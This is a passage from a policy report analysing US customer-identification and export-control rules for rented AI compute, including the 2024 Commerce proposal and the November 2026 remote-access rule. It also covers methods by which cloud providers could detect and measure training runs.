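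Commerce relied on the American provider's power to cut off foreign resellers. The provider had to make sure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, give Commerce a copy within ten days if asked, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem. Resellers also had to report large training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as one with an account at a US provider, so a second reseller who rented from the first would apparently have been just another customer. It is unclear whether anyone would have had to identify the people that second reseller served.

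Violations carried civil penalties of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Of the four roles, the proposal mostly covered keeping records and verifying identity. Providers would have had to tell Commerce how they detected large training runs, but not to check what customers told them about their models. A provider that learned of a 90-day run when the customer signed would have reported it in the first weeks, but the rule gave nobody the power to halt the run. Commerce's strongest tool was a "special measure", an order restricting the accounts of a foreign person or of customers in a foreign country. It was meant for malicious cyber activity, and providers would have had at least 180 days to carry it out, so a 90-day run could have finished first.

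### Would a marketplace or a peer-to-peer network have counted?

Commerce wrote the definition with cloud providers in mind, and the proposal does not discuss marketplaces or networks of independent hosts. Below are the results of reading the text clause by clause.

| Clause | Compute marketplace | Peer-to-peer network |
|---|---|---|
| Offers processing or other basic computing resources | Yes | Yes, if a coordinator uses the hosts' machines |
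| The customer can run software that is not predefined | Yes, where customers rent a machine and load their own programs | Doubtful, if hosts run one fixed training program |
| The customer typically does not control the hardware | Yes | Yes, for the coordinator |
| A US person owns the product, or it operates in the US | Yes for machines in the US; probably yes for everything on an American platform | Yes for machines that are in the US or that Americans own |
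| A US person offers it | An American platform, and perhaps each American host | Each American host, but probably not the network |
| There is an "account", a formal business relationship with recorded transactions | Yes, with the platform | Usually not |

An American marketplace would almost certainly have counted as a provider, because it offers computing capacity, opens accounts and takes payment, and the definition does not require a provider to own the machines.

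On a literal reading, a host in Ohio who lists four graphics cards on a marketplace is a US provider, and so needs a written identification programme and an annual certification. The cards are in the United States, the host is a US person, and customers run their own software on the cards. Commerce set no minimum size. It considered exempting small firms but decided against it because it thought even a small one could give attackers a way into the wider network. The host's best defence would have been that a customer is defined as someone who contracts with the provider for an account, and a marketplace customer usually contracts with the platform.

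That defence works less well if the platform is foreign. The platform would then look like the host's foreign reseller, and the owner of four graphics cards would have had to obtain the platform's identification programme and leave if the platform did not comply. A single host could not realistically supervise a platform, and I doubt anyone at Commerce intended that requirement.

A peer-to-peer network raises a different problem. The definition of an "entity" included any group or other organisation, which is broad enough to cover a network with no company behind it. But a US person had to be a citizen or permanent resident, a body organised under American law, or someone located in the United States, and a group of hosts spread over many countries is none of these. A customer also had to have an account, which meant a formal business relationship. A cryptographic key on a public ledger is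 hardly that, even if the ledger records every payment a host receives. Without an account, there is no customer under the rule and so nobody to identify.

The duty to report training applied to any "transaction", whether or not there was an account. A transaction meant any transfer of value, which would seem to include a payment in digital tokens. So if the other clauses applied, an American host who knew it was helping a foreign coordinator train a large model would have had to report it, and the host could hardly have claimed ignorance if the project advertised the run publicly. Commerce might then have received hundreds of reports about one run, each from a host with a tiny part in it. More probably it would have received none, because few hosts would have known about the rule.

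### What did the industry object to?

Commerce asked for comments in September 2021, when only the order on hackers existed, and received 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2024 text drew on many of them, and Commerce responds to several in the preamble.

Most commenters expected the checks to be expensive. Commerce responded by letting each provider design a programme to suit its size and risks, and by offering an exemption to firms with a good programme for deterring abuse. The exemption did not cover reports on AI training. Commerce estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. The low estimate is based on 25 providers and the high one on 1,837. Commerce reached the higher count by including every telecommunications reseller in the country, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

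Both figures are also based on few new accounts, at most 1,000 per firm per year, and on a manager spending about 20 minutes (roughly $39) on each. At that rate, a cloud provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million, though a firm of that size would presumably automate the work. Commerce could not quantify the benefits.

Other commenters doubted that the checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to get round identity verification. Commerce did not answer this directly. The objection is stronger for hacking than for AI training. An attacker needs a cheap server for a few days, while a developer of a leading model must pay for thousands of chips for months. A false identity is much harder to keep up for that long. Shell companies would still be a problem, as they have been for banks.

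Some commenters raised privacy concerns, particularly whether the checks would comply with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce held that they would, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exception applied. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and told providers to limit which employees could see the records. Heim and colleagues favour customer checks but worried that some of the proposed measures were too broad and might breach confidentiality.

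Another fear was that foreign customers might move to clouds based elsewhere if Commerce could order restrictions on whole countries. Commerce answered that before imposing a special measure, it would have to consider whether the measure put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. Commerce could still impose the measure after considering this.

In 2024, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* observed that the AI definition could cover every sufficiently large model, while Commerce had left the technical limits to be set later. A provider could not have worked out from the proposal which training runs it would have to report. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, argued that the definition of an IaaS product "lacks a coherent and rational scope", and that Commerce should gather more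 evidence before adopting any requirement. The complaint about scope seems fair to me, because Commerce itself read the definition as covering content delivery networks and proxy services, which have little to do with training AI models.

### What has become of the proposal?

Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, so the objections raised in the comments never received an official answer. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the text as proposed and not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025.

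The proposal has lost part of its legal basis. When Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction to make providers report AI training and police their foreign resellers. The customer checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which appears to remain in force. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities cited that order and omitted Biden's. The emergency-powers statute behind both orders is still used for cybersecurity. Trump relied on it in June 2025 when he amended another of Biden's orders (Federal Register, 2025).

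Commerce could therefore probably still finish the identity-check rules. It might keep some of the reseller duties too, because the 2021 order also mentions sub-lessees. The reports on AI training would be much harder to justify without a new order or a statute, because the customer-check provisions of the 2021 order cover who account holders are, not what they train.

Few other governments seem to have tried anything similar for AI. California's vetoed SB 1047 was closer to Egan and Heim's design than the federal proposal was, because its customer checks would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed the United States, China, the EU and the UK among the jurisdictions trying to impose reporting requirements on AI firms and compute providers. The EU ended up putting the duties on developers, and the UK does not appear to have proposed customer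 checks for clouds. India went further in one respect in 2022, when its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres and cloud providers to record customers' validated names and addresses, their ownership and their purpose in hiring the service, and to keep the records for five years. Like the American order of 2021, that was a cybersecurity measure with no compute threshold.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to customer checks through export controls. It had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside those controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule requires suppliers of advanced chips to ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres are tied to China or other restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On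 Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

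## How does the US rule of November 2026 reach rented capacity?

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence. For years the controls seemed to apply only to the chips, so a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of the chips as demand fell in China, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026).

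The US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026. The rule took effect before the Bureau had considered public comments, and the Bureau is taking comments until mid-January 2027. Unlike the laws on AI developers, the rule puts duties on companies that sell, own or run advanced chips.

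### What section 744.24 covers

The main new provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a licence to export these, reexport them (ship them from one foreign country to another) or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from certain countries. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

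The countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, a list of places under a US arms embargo that includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and about 20 others. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is restricted and the Singapore office of a German company is not.

A data centre can also come under the rule by renting out chips it already owns. Suppose an operator in Indonesia lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local firms, and in 2027 it rents 900 of them to a Chinese company. The chips stay where they are, but the Bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence. The duty to get one falls on whoever possesses the equipment, even if that company had no part in the original export, according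 to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

Sellers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer of this in writing and keep a record of the warning, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers. Separately, it now requires a licence for any shipment of the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files monthly reports.

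### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. Doubling the rate turns it into FLOP/s, so for the H100 at 16-bit precision:

989.5 trillion FLOP/s × 16 bits = 15,832 TPP

The chip runs faster at 8-bit precision, but its TPP stays the same because each operation has half as many bits. TPP therefore avoids the problem that number formats cause for the EU's count.

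Each H100 counts for 15,832 toward the threshold of 12,000,000, so 758 of them exceed it. The National Law Review gives the figure as 334 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 574 for AMD's MI325X. Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, also exceed the threshold.

Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the capacity threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The table uses Denain and Wu's rental prices and shows what 758 H100s could do if a customer ran them at 40% of peak speed on a single model.

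| Time | Training compute | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $27,000–55,000 |
| 4 days | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.1–0.2 million |
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.5–4.9 million |
| 1 year | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | $10–20 million |

At that speed, a customer would need about 386 days to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The US rule therefore affects much smaller customers than the laws on frontier developers.

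Section 744.24 of the rule uses none of these totals. It sets a capacity threshold tied to the customer's nationality and does not appear to include a minimum period. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, although it can perform only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, while one that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it and can perform 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times as much. A Japanese company could rent 33,000 H100s in Norway for a 10^26 FLOP run without needing a licence under this section.

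The purpose of the computing rarely matters. The Bureau justifies the rule by the danger that restricted companies will train or run advanced models, so the rule also covers a Chinese firm that rents 800 H100s only to run a model that answers its customers' questions.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined a capacity threshold with a training threshold. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, or to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). An exception let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

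The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule formally rescinds it, including the control on model weights. The new threshold is less than half the old allowance, but the old allowance counted chips shipped to one buyer in a year, whereas the new threshold counts the capacity that restricted companies can use, regardless of who bought the chips.

### What does a seller have to know?

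A seller needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of that use, as it did in the 2024 proposal.

Under a note to the section, a seller must also obtain information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks, and be able to give it to the Bureau, to show that it lacks knowledge. Those checks must cover whether anyone based in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

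For example, a Dutch distributor might receive an order for 1,000 H100s from a Norwegian data centre operator. If the operator will not say how it checks its customers, the distributor must resolve the doubt another way or apply for a licence, even if every customer is Norwegian. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to identify their customers, but under the November 2026 rule the pressure on them comes from their chip suppliers.

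This should work well on data centres that keep buying chips, but it will work less well on an operator that already has all the hardware it needs, because no seller is asking it questions. That operator has to apply the change-of-use rule to itself. If it does not, the Bureau can threaten it with future export restrictions or put it on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology.

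Checking a data centre's direct customers may also not be enough, because the rule covers compute supplied "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation that "for" includes situations where a customer from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one.

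The last of these could cover a lot of ordinary business. For example, a French company might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to run its chatbot and sell access to a Chinese bank. If the data centre knows about the bank, it may need a licence, but it is unclear how much of the capacity would count as "for" the bank. If the bank generates 5% of the traffic, its share is 50 chips, far below the threshold, but all 1,000 chips are well above it. The data centre would need the French company's sales records to calculate the bank's share. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that data centres may need to amend their contracts with customers, and that customers may need to amend their terms with their own customers.

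A US rule of January 2026 had already set a related condition on chip sales to China. It allows some of these sales only if the buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

### Deadline and exception

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by that date is not enough. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

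The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though the Bureau probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. More strangely, as WilmerHale points out, the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. A data centre that bought its chips in 2024 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since has neither received new chips nor changed how it uses the old ones. The Bureau seems to have included the 90-day clause to reach such data centres.

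The exception covers a "commercial recommender system", which a company uses only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to decide which shoes to show each shopper. The supplier must report the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. The exception excludes anything that generates new content, so it no longer applies if the system also writes the product descriptions. To use the exception, a supplier therefore has to know something about what its customer runs, which it doesn't need to know to apply the threshold.

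The exception may also be less secure than it looks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's preamble contradicts it by letting operators that serve recommender systems continue for 90 days before they need a licence.

### The older test of half a site's compute

The Bureau also announced its reading of section 744.23(a)(3), a 2023 control that requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau now holds that the section also covers chips sent to a data centre abroad if such an entity bought them or is the main remote user, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the site's total compute. Many companies had taken the section to cover only chips that such an entity would receive.

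This test depends on the customer's share and does not seem to have a minimum size, so it can cover sites far below the new threshold. In each case below, one Chinese company rents H100s at a single site outside the United States.

| Chips at the site | Chips rented to the Chinese company | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | More than 50% of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | No (1.9 million) | Yes (60%) |
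| 1,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | Yes (80%) |
| 2,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | No (40%) |
| 100,000 | 700 | No (11.1 million) | No (0.7%) |

The Bureau says that the older control has always had this meaning, and that companies should voluntarily disclose any violations. On this reading, companies that built data centres for Chinese tenants after 2023 might have broken the law at the time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deals contestable. The National Law Review is more sarcastic about a prohibition that companies learned of three years later. It also notes that the Bureau, when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would limit cloud services to China. A company that relied on that announcement could reasonably complain.

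### Whose capacity is added together?

Under section 744.24, the 12,000,000 TPP can be at one data centre or across "linked data centers", facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A cloud provider that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Japan and 400 in South Korea, and moves the customer's jobs between them, has supplied 800 H100s. If the two sites share nothing, each apparently counts separately. This rule will often be hard to apply to large clouds, because their customers share hardware and their software constantly moves work around.

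Lawyers disagree about whether to add up separate customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, together they have 15.8 million TPP, but each alone is far below the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule leaves this unresolved and advises operators to measure aggregate TPP across their whole customer base. Katten recommends tracking it for each customer group. The regulation refers to "companies" in the plural, whereas the Bureau's explanation refers to "an entity". Whether many mid-sized clouds in Asia need a licence probably depends on the answer. Morrison Foerster lists the aggregation method among the issues for companies to raise in their comments.

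The rule has no way to add up what one customer rents from several unconnected suppliers, because each supplier can count only the capacity it provides itself. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four clouds, and no single rental would exceed the threshold. If it could make all 2,800 work together at 40% of peak speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 104 days.

### Applying the rule to a reseller

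The Bureau wrote the rule with data centres in mind, but the rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists resellers among the businesses it affects. Suppose a cloud provider in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. Those 800 chips total 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. All the chips are in one building, so it doesn't matter whether any sites are linked.

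The cloud provider, not the reseller, probably needs the licence. WilmerHale describes the duty as falling on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and a reseller that only logs in from Singapore does not possess it. But the reseller knows the customer. If it refuses to tell the cloud provider who the customer is, the cloud provider cannot answer its chip supplier's questions, and the supplier must presume the worst about the next shipment. The cloud provider therefore has a strong reason to drop a secretive reseller. Katten suggests contract terms that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit and suspend customers.

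The rule works less well if the reseller splits one customer's 900 H100s, or 14.2 million TPP, evenly across three clouds, because each cloud provider sees only a third of the total. The sites might count as linked if the reseller's software pools them into one service. Even then, only the reseller could work out the total, and it has no chips of its own to license.

### Applying it to a marketplace

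The rule does not seem to address marketplaces. If a platform had 100 hosts in ten countries, each with one server of eight H100s, a Chinese customer who rented them all would have 800 chips. That is again above the threshold, although it is doubtful whether one server in a small office is a "data center".

Listing machines on the same website probably does not link them. The hosts share a billing system, but they do not balance workloads or replicate one another's data. The machines are more likely to count as linked if the platform's software moves jobs to another host when a machine fails. It is unclear whether the hosts' sites would be linked if the customer, rather than the hosts or the platform, connected the rented machines.

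An even bigger problem is that the hosts might need a licence because they possess the chips, but they lack the customer information, which the platform holds. The rule works best when one company has both the chips and the customer records.

The presumption against silence could still cause trouble for small hosts. A distributor that sells eight H100s to a host in Poland has to ask about the host's customer checks, and the host can only pass on what the platform tells it. The distributor could perhaps resolve the red flag by pointing out that eight chips total about 127,000 TPP, 1% of the threshold. That would be a good answer for an independent host, but a weak one if the host's machines are part of a linked pool.

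In such cases, the Bureau can also inform a particular company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain people or destinations. It could use this power against a large host or a distributor that supplies many hosts, but it is less clear that the power covers a platform that never ships anything.

### Applying it to a peer-to-peer network

Peer-to-peer hosts that train one model together fit the definition of linked sites better than marketplace hosts do. Their machines exchange results over the internet, often hold copies of the same model, and may take over the work of a machine that drops out. The National Law Review quotes the Bureau as including "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", so ordinary internet connections could be enough, which they were not under Biden's order.

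Suppose a Chinese company coordinates a project to which 200 hosts together contribute 1,000 H100s. If the project's public page names the company and shows the total capacity, the hosts could hardly claim ignorance, and on a strict reading each host outside the United States would need a licence. The rule would therefore reach more suppliers than the 2024 proposal, which covered only American ones, because export controls apply to the chips whatever their owner's nationality.

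If the coordinator is anonymous, a seller cannot check where it is headquartered. A data centre that joins the network cannot tell the seller who benefits, so the seller would have to presume knowledge or resolve the doubt. But no seller will question a host that already owns eight H100s and plans to buy no more. A ban on future purchases would also matter little to that host, and the Bureau is unlikely to pursue 200 small owners in 30 countries.

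The broad word "for" also causes difficulty when a network publishes its finished model for anyone to download. Chinese companies could use the model, and the Bureau's explanation includes customers that provide models to restricted companies. Read literally, the rule would then cover almost any large open model trained outside the United States, whether on a network or in an ordinary data centre. The Bureau is unlikely to have meant this, since the same rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

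### Why do sites in the United States fall outside?

Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Ohio is none of these, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not reach compute rented from American sites. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s from an American cloud provider's site in the United States without anyone needing a licence under this section. If it rents them from the same provider's site in Ireland, the provider needs a licence, because the rule has no exception for foreign sites run by American companies.

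Other laws may still restrict such a customer in Ohio, but the gap is odd for a rule meant to keep American computing power from restricted companies. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have complemented the rule by covering American providers with foreign customers. It is also unclear whether the capacity of an American site counts when a cloud provider links it to a foreign one. If a Chinese customer uses 400 H100s in Ohio and 400 in Ireland through one pooled service, the total is over the threshold, but only the Irish half could need a licence.

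### Does the Bureau have the authority?

The Bureau's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export dates from a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the reason: "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology".

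The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would widen its powers by letting it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology such as AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers that the Bureau thought it needed the new statute, and says it is now unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

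The Bureau's answer is reasonable as applied to sellers. Section 744.24 requires a licence to ship chips, which is the Bureau's ordinary business, and existing controls already depend on how a buyer will use the goods. Wiley takes the similar view that the rule narrows the old advice without entirely overturning it.

The argument is weaker for a foreign data centre that already has its chips. It is hard to call a new rental contract a "transfer" of hardware that has not moved, and the 90-day clause can apply even when the contract is old. A court might therefore uphold the duties on sellers and strike down those on operators, which would leave marketplace hosts and peer-to-peer contributors free to rent out the chips they already own.

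## What can a supplier know about a customer's training run?

Under the November 2026 export rule, a supplier mainly needs to know who its customers are and how many chips they rent. To apply a training threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, it would also have to know whether a customer is training a model and how many operations the training has taken. The table shows what relevant information cloud providers already have. It draws on Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several.

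| Data | Does a cloud provider hold it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Chips rented, how they are linked, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Whether a large run was possible, and its maximum size | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes, for maintenance | Training or other work; rough compute | Partly, at a cost in speed |
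| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Training or other work; closer estimate of compute | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the model is and how the customer trained it | Unclear |

### Who is the customer?

Providers hold customers' names and payment details, and some also hold identity documents and tax numbers. These records are enough for billing, but a provider can't be sure from them who the customer is. Heim and colleagues point to websites that claim to use AI to generate convincing photographs of fake identity cards.

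A provider can ask for much more information when a customer wants thousands of chips. Egan and Heim expect companies to have their ownership records ready, because banks already ask for them. If a customer's owners remain unclear, Heim and colleagues would borrow "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer and the people behind it. Such a report would be excessive for a student renting one chip, but it is a small expense for a customer about to spend $11–21 million, the rental cost of a 10^25 FLOP run.

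When two subsidiaries of the same company rent from one cloud provider under different names, the provider can add up their usage only if it knows they have the same parent.

Identity checks are less useful for finding out what a customer intends to do. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, partly because training a large model and running one for users both take a lot of computing.

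### Is the customer training a model?

In each cycle of training, the model processes a batch of data, and the software calculates how each parameter should change and then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the first step. When many chips train one model together, they must also exchange results in every cycle, so their activity tends to rise and fall together, often about once a second. Chips that handle users' requests have a less regular pattern, because the requests arrive at random and vary in length.

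The crudest test uses only the customer's order. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them is more likely to be training a large model than one that rents the same chips unconnected. But the order shows only what the customer could do with the chips, and large AI services also need big clusters.

A more precise test looks for patterns typical of training in readings from the machines, a method Heim and colleagues call "workload classification". They cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, but doubt that commercial clouds would see the same result. Such studies mostly used jobs that the researchers ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

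Newer experiments have done somewhat better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to separate training from inference and from other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Without access to any code or data, the classifier was 98.2% accurate, catching 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other runs.

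Even at those rates, most alarms could be false if training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training. The classifier should catch 9 or 10 of them, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990 jobs, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A provider could set a stricter cut-off, which would miss some training, or check only customers with enough chips for a large run. Checking only those customers seems better, since the laws concern only large runs and the size of an order is the hardest thing to fake. But Rahman and Tajdari's machines had at most eight chips each, while a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days needs about 3,300 chips.

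These readings suit a cloud provider monitoring a customer, because the provider usually controls the machine. They are less useful to a regulator monitoring a provider, or monitoring a developer with its own data centre, because whoever runs the hardware can falsify what it reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to avoid this problem by clamping a current probe to the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen before. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise. However, they tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip it wanted to monitor.

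A power meter on the whole building would be simpler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) noted in April that nobody had published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported one in October. It simulated a data centre in which one job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and tested whether an outside meter could show if that job was training or inference. The method looks for the regular rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. With at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

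A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% still means about three false alarms a day at a site that never trains, though an inspector could look at a whole day's readings together. The larger problems are that the data came from a model rather than a real building, and that any other load with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

All these detection rates are for customers who do not try to hide what they are doing. Accuracy can fall when customers disguise their workloads, although disguising a large run usually wastes computing. Ansari considers workload classification ready for use only where customers cooperate.

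Even if a provider could perfectly classify workloads as training or inference, it could not tell from that alone how much compute counts under the law. For example, generating synthetic data that is not made public is inference, but it counts towards the EU's 10^25 threshold. A provider that counted only training would miss this compute, and one that also counted all inference would include the compute used to answer ordinary users.

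### How much compute has the customer used?

Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting" and describe two ways to do it. The theoretical method uses billing records and an assumed share of the chips' peak speed, while the empirical method uses measurements of what the chips did.

Suppose a customer rents 3,300 H100s for 90 days. The provider's estimate of the run's total compute depends heavily on the share of peak performance it assumes. The first three rows use shares cited earlier, which come from a range of real and estimated training runs.

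| Assumed share of peak (16-bit) | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| 15% | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 56% | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100%, the theoretical maximum | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The billing records therefore cannot show whether this customer crossed the threshold. Such records are more useful for showing that a customer stayed below it than for showing that one crossed it. A customer that rented 300 H100s for the same 90 days could have performed at most 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP on them, or 4.6 × 10^24 using 8-bit arithmetic throughout, so it cannot have passed 10^25 on that provider's machines alone.

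Providers can use measurements to narrow their estimate of how much computation a customer has used. An H100 has counters that track the operations it performs, and memory traffic gives another indication. Power use also helps, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip. Heim and colleagues note that monitoring individual customers through chip counters would be unusual, and that providers would have to set out the policy in their terms of service.

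On a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets the whole machine and runs all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and can see how much power the machine draws, but it can't easily observe what the chips are doing.

Even an exact count would include experiments and failed runs, unless the provider could sort the operations by job.

A regulator could use these records to catch a developer that under-reports. The EU's Joint Research Centre, in a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, proposes comparing the developer's figure with the cloud provider's. However, estimates based on hardware and estimates based on a model's parameters can differ by a factor of two. If a developer reports 7 × 10^24 FLOP and its cloud provider estimates 1.4 × 10^25, both may have reported honestly. The study treats a gap of more than ten times as implausible enough to be evidence of a violation.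 For gaps between two and ten times, the regulator would have to ask for more details.

### What stays hidden without the customer's code or data?

A provider can't tell which data a customer trained on, how it designed the model, or whether it ran a particular safety test. It also can't readily tell whether a run started from scratch or continued from a model the customer had trained elsewhere. Several rules depend on facts like these. For example, the revoked US order set a lower threshold for biological models, but a run on protein sequences may look much like one on English text to a cloud provider. When an EU developer merges models, a provider may see only the last step, which uses little compute.

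Cloud providers avoid looking at customers' code and data. According to Heim and colleagues, they look only with permission, to keep a cluster working, or when the law compels them.

Confidential computing might let a customer prove selected facts about a training run without revealing the rest. Many modern processors, including the H100, can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The hardware can then produce a signed description of the software it is running (remote attestation). A regulator or provider checks the signature and compares the description with the software the customer promised to use. If that software also records, for example, the number of operations or the result of a safety test, the regulator can trust the record without seeing the model.

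Attestation is less mature for proving facts about training than for protecting data. Heim and colleagues found some work on proving how much compute a run used or which data went into it, but one of the methods they cite still required the customer to share sensitive data with the checker. Attestation also covers only the jobs that a customer chooses to prove, so a developer could give a valid proof for one model and not disclose another. The protection that makes customers willing to take part also prevents the provider from inspecting a job when it has doubts.

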